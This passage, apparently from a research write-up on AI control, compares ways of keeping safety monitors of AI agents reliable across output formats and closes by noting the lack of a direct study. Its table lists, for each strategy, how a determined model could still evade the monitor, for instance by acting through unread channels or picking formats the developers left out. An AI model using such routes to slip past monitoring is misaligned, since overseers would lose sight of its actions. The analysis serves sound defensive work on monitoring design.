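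A monitor trained this way is still unreliable on formats that its developers left out, and its confidence scores may not reflect this. ShellPlan and VALID, by contrast, detect at least some of the outputs they can't handle and do not pass them. A cascade like the one for Gemini falls in between, since it sends uncertain cases to a stronger monitor but accepts the probe's result when the probe is confident and wrong.

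### How the strategies compare

| Strategy | Cost to the model's work | Coverage | What a determined model could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | The format tax, and the loss of general tools if the schema excludes them | Everything the grammar restricts, but not free text | Pick permitted values that the monitor misses |
| Exact translation | None for commands the parser accepts; others need approval | Reversible notations and a restricted shell language | Pick harmful actions that translate correctly but look routine |
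| Translation by a model | Extra computation and some wrongly blocked outputs | Anything the translator understands | Write text that the translator misreads |
| Selecting the monitor's input | Few blocked actions in ordinary use | Only the channels that the monitor reads | Act through another channel, or argue inside a tool call |
| Rejecting unlikely outputs | Correct answers lost, more of them at stricter limits | Whatever the guide finds unfamiliar | Do harm in familiar words |
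| Training on varied formats | None from the format itself | Formats similar to those in training | Search for a format that the developers left out |

If only the agent's capability matters, training the monitor looks best, followed by exact translation for models that can keep to the accepted commands. Neither makes the agent reason inside a schema. A fixed format gives better coverage when the whole output consists of short lists of values, because the operator can then test every possible record. The alternatives all leave too many possible outputs for that.

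The last column matters less when drift is accidental, because an occasional misreading then causes only an occasional error. Every strategy in the table leaves a gap that deliberate evasion could exploit, and most also depend on whether the monitor has enough information about the situation. Combining strategies can close some of the gaps. For example, an operator could select the tool calls, translate those that parse exactly, and send the rest to a stronger monitor, but an attacker would then target the route with the weakest check.

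A direct comparison would run one agent and one trained monitor on the same tasks, with and without an enforced format, and measure the agent's task accuracy and the monitor's miss and false-positive rates. I have found no such study. The ShellPlan benchmark is the closest, because it counts both successful attacks and completed tasks. But Li compared an agent behind a rule-based gate with one without a gate, so the results can't separate the effect of the restricted language from the effect of the rules about what each command may do.
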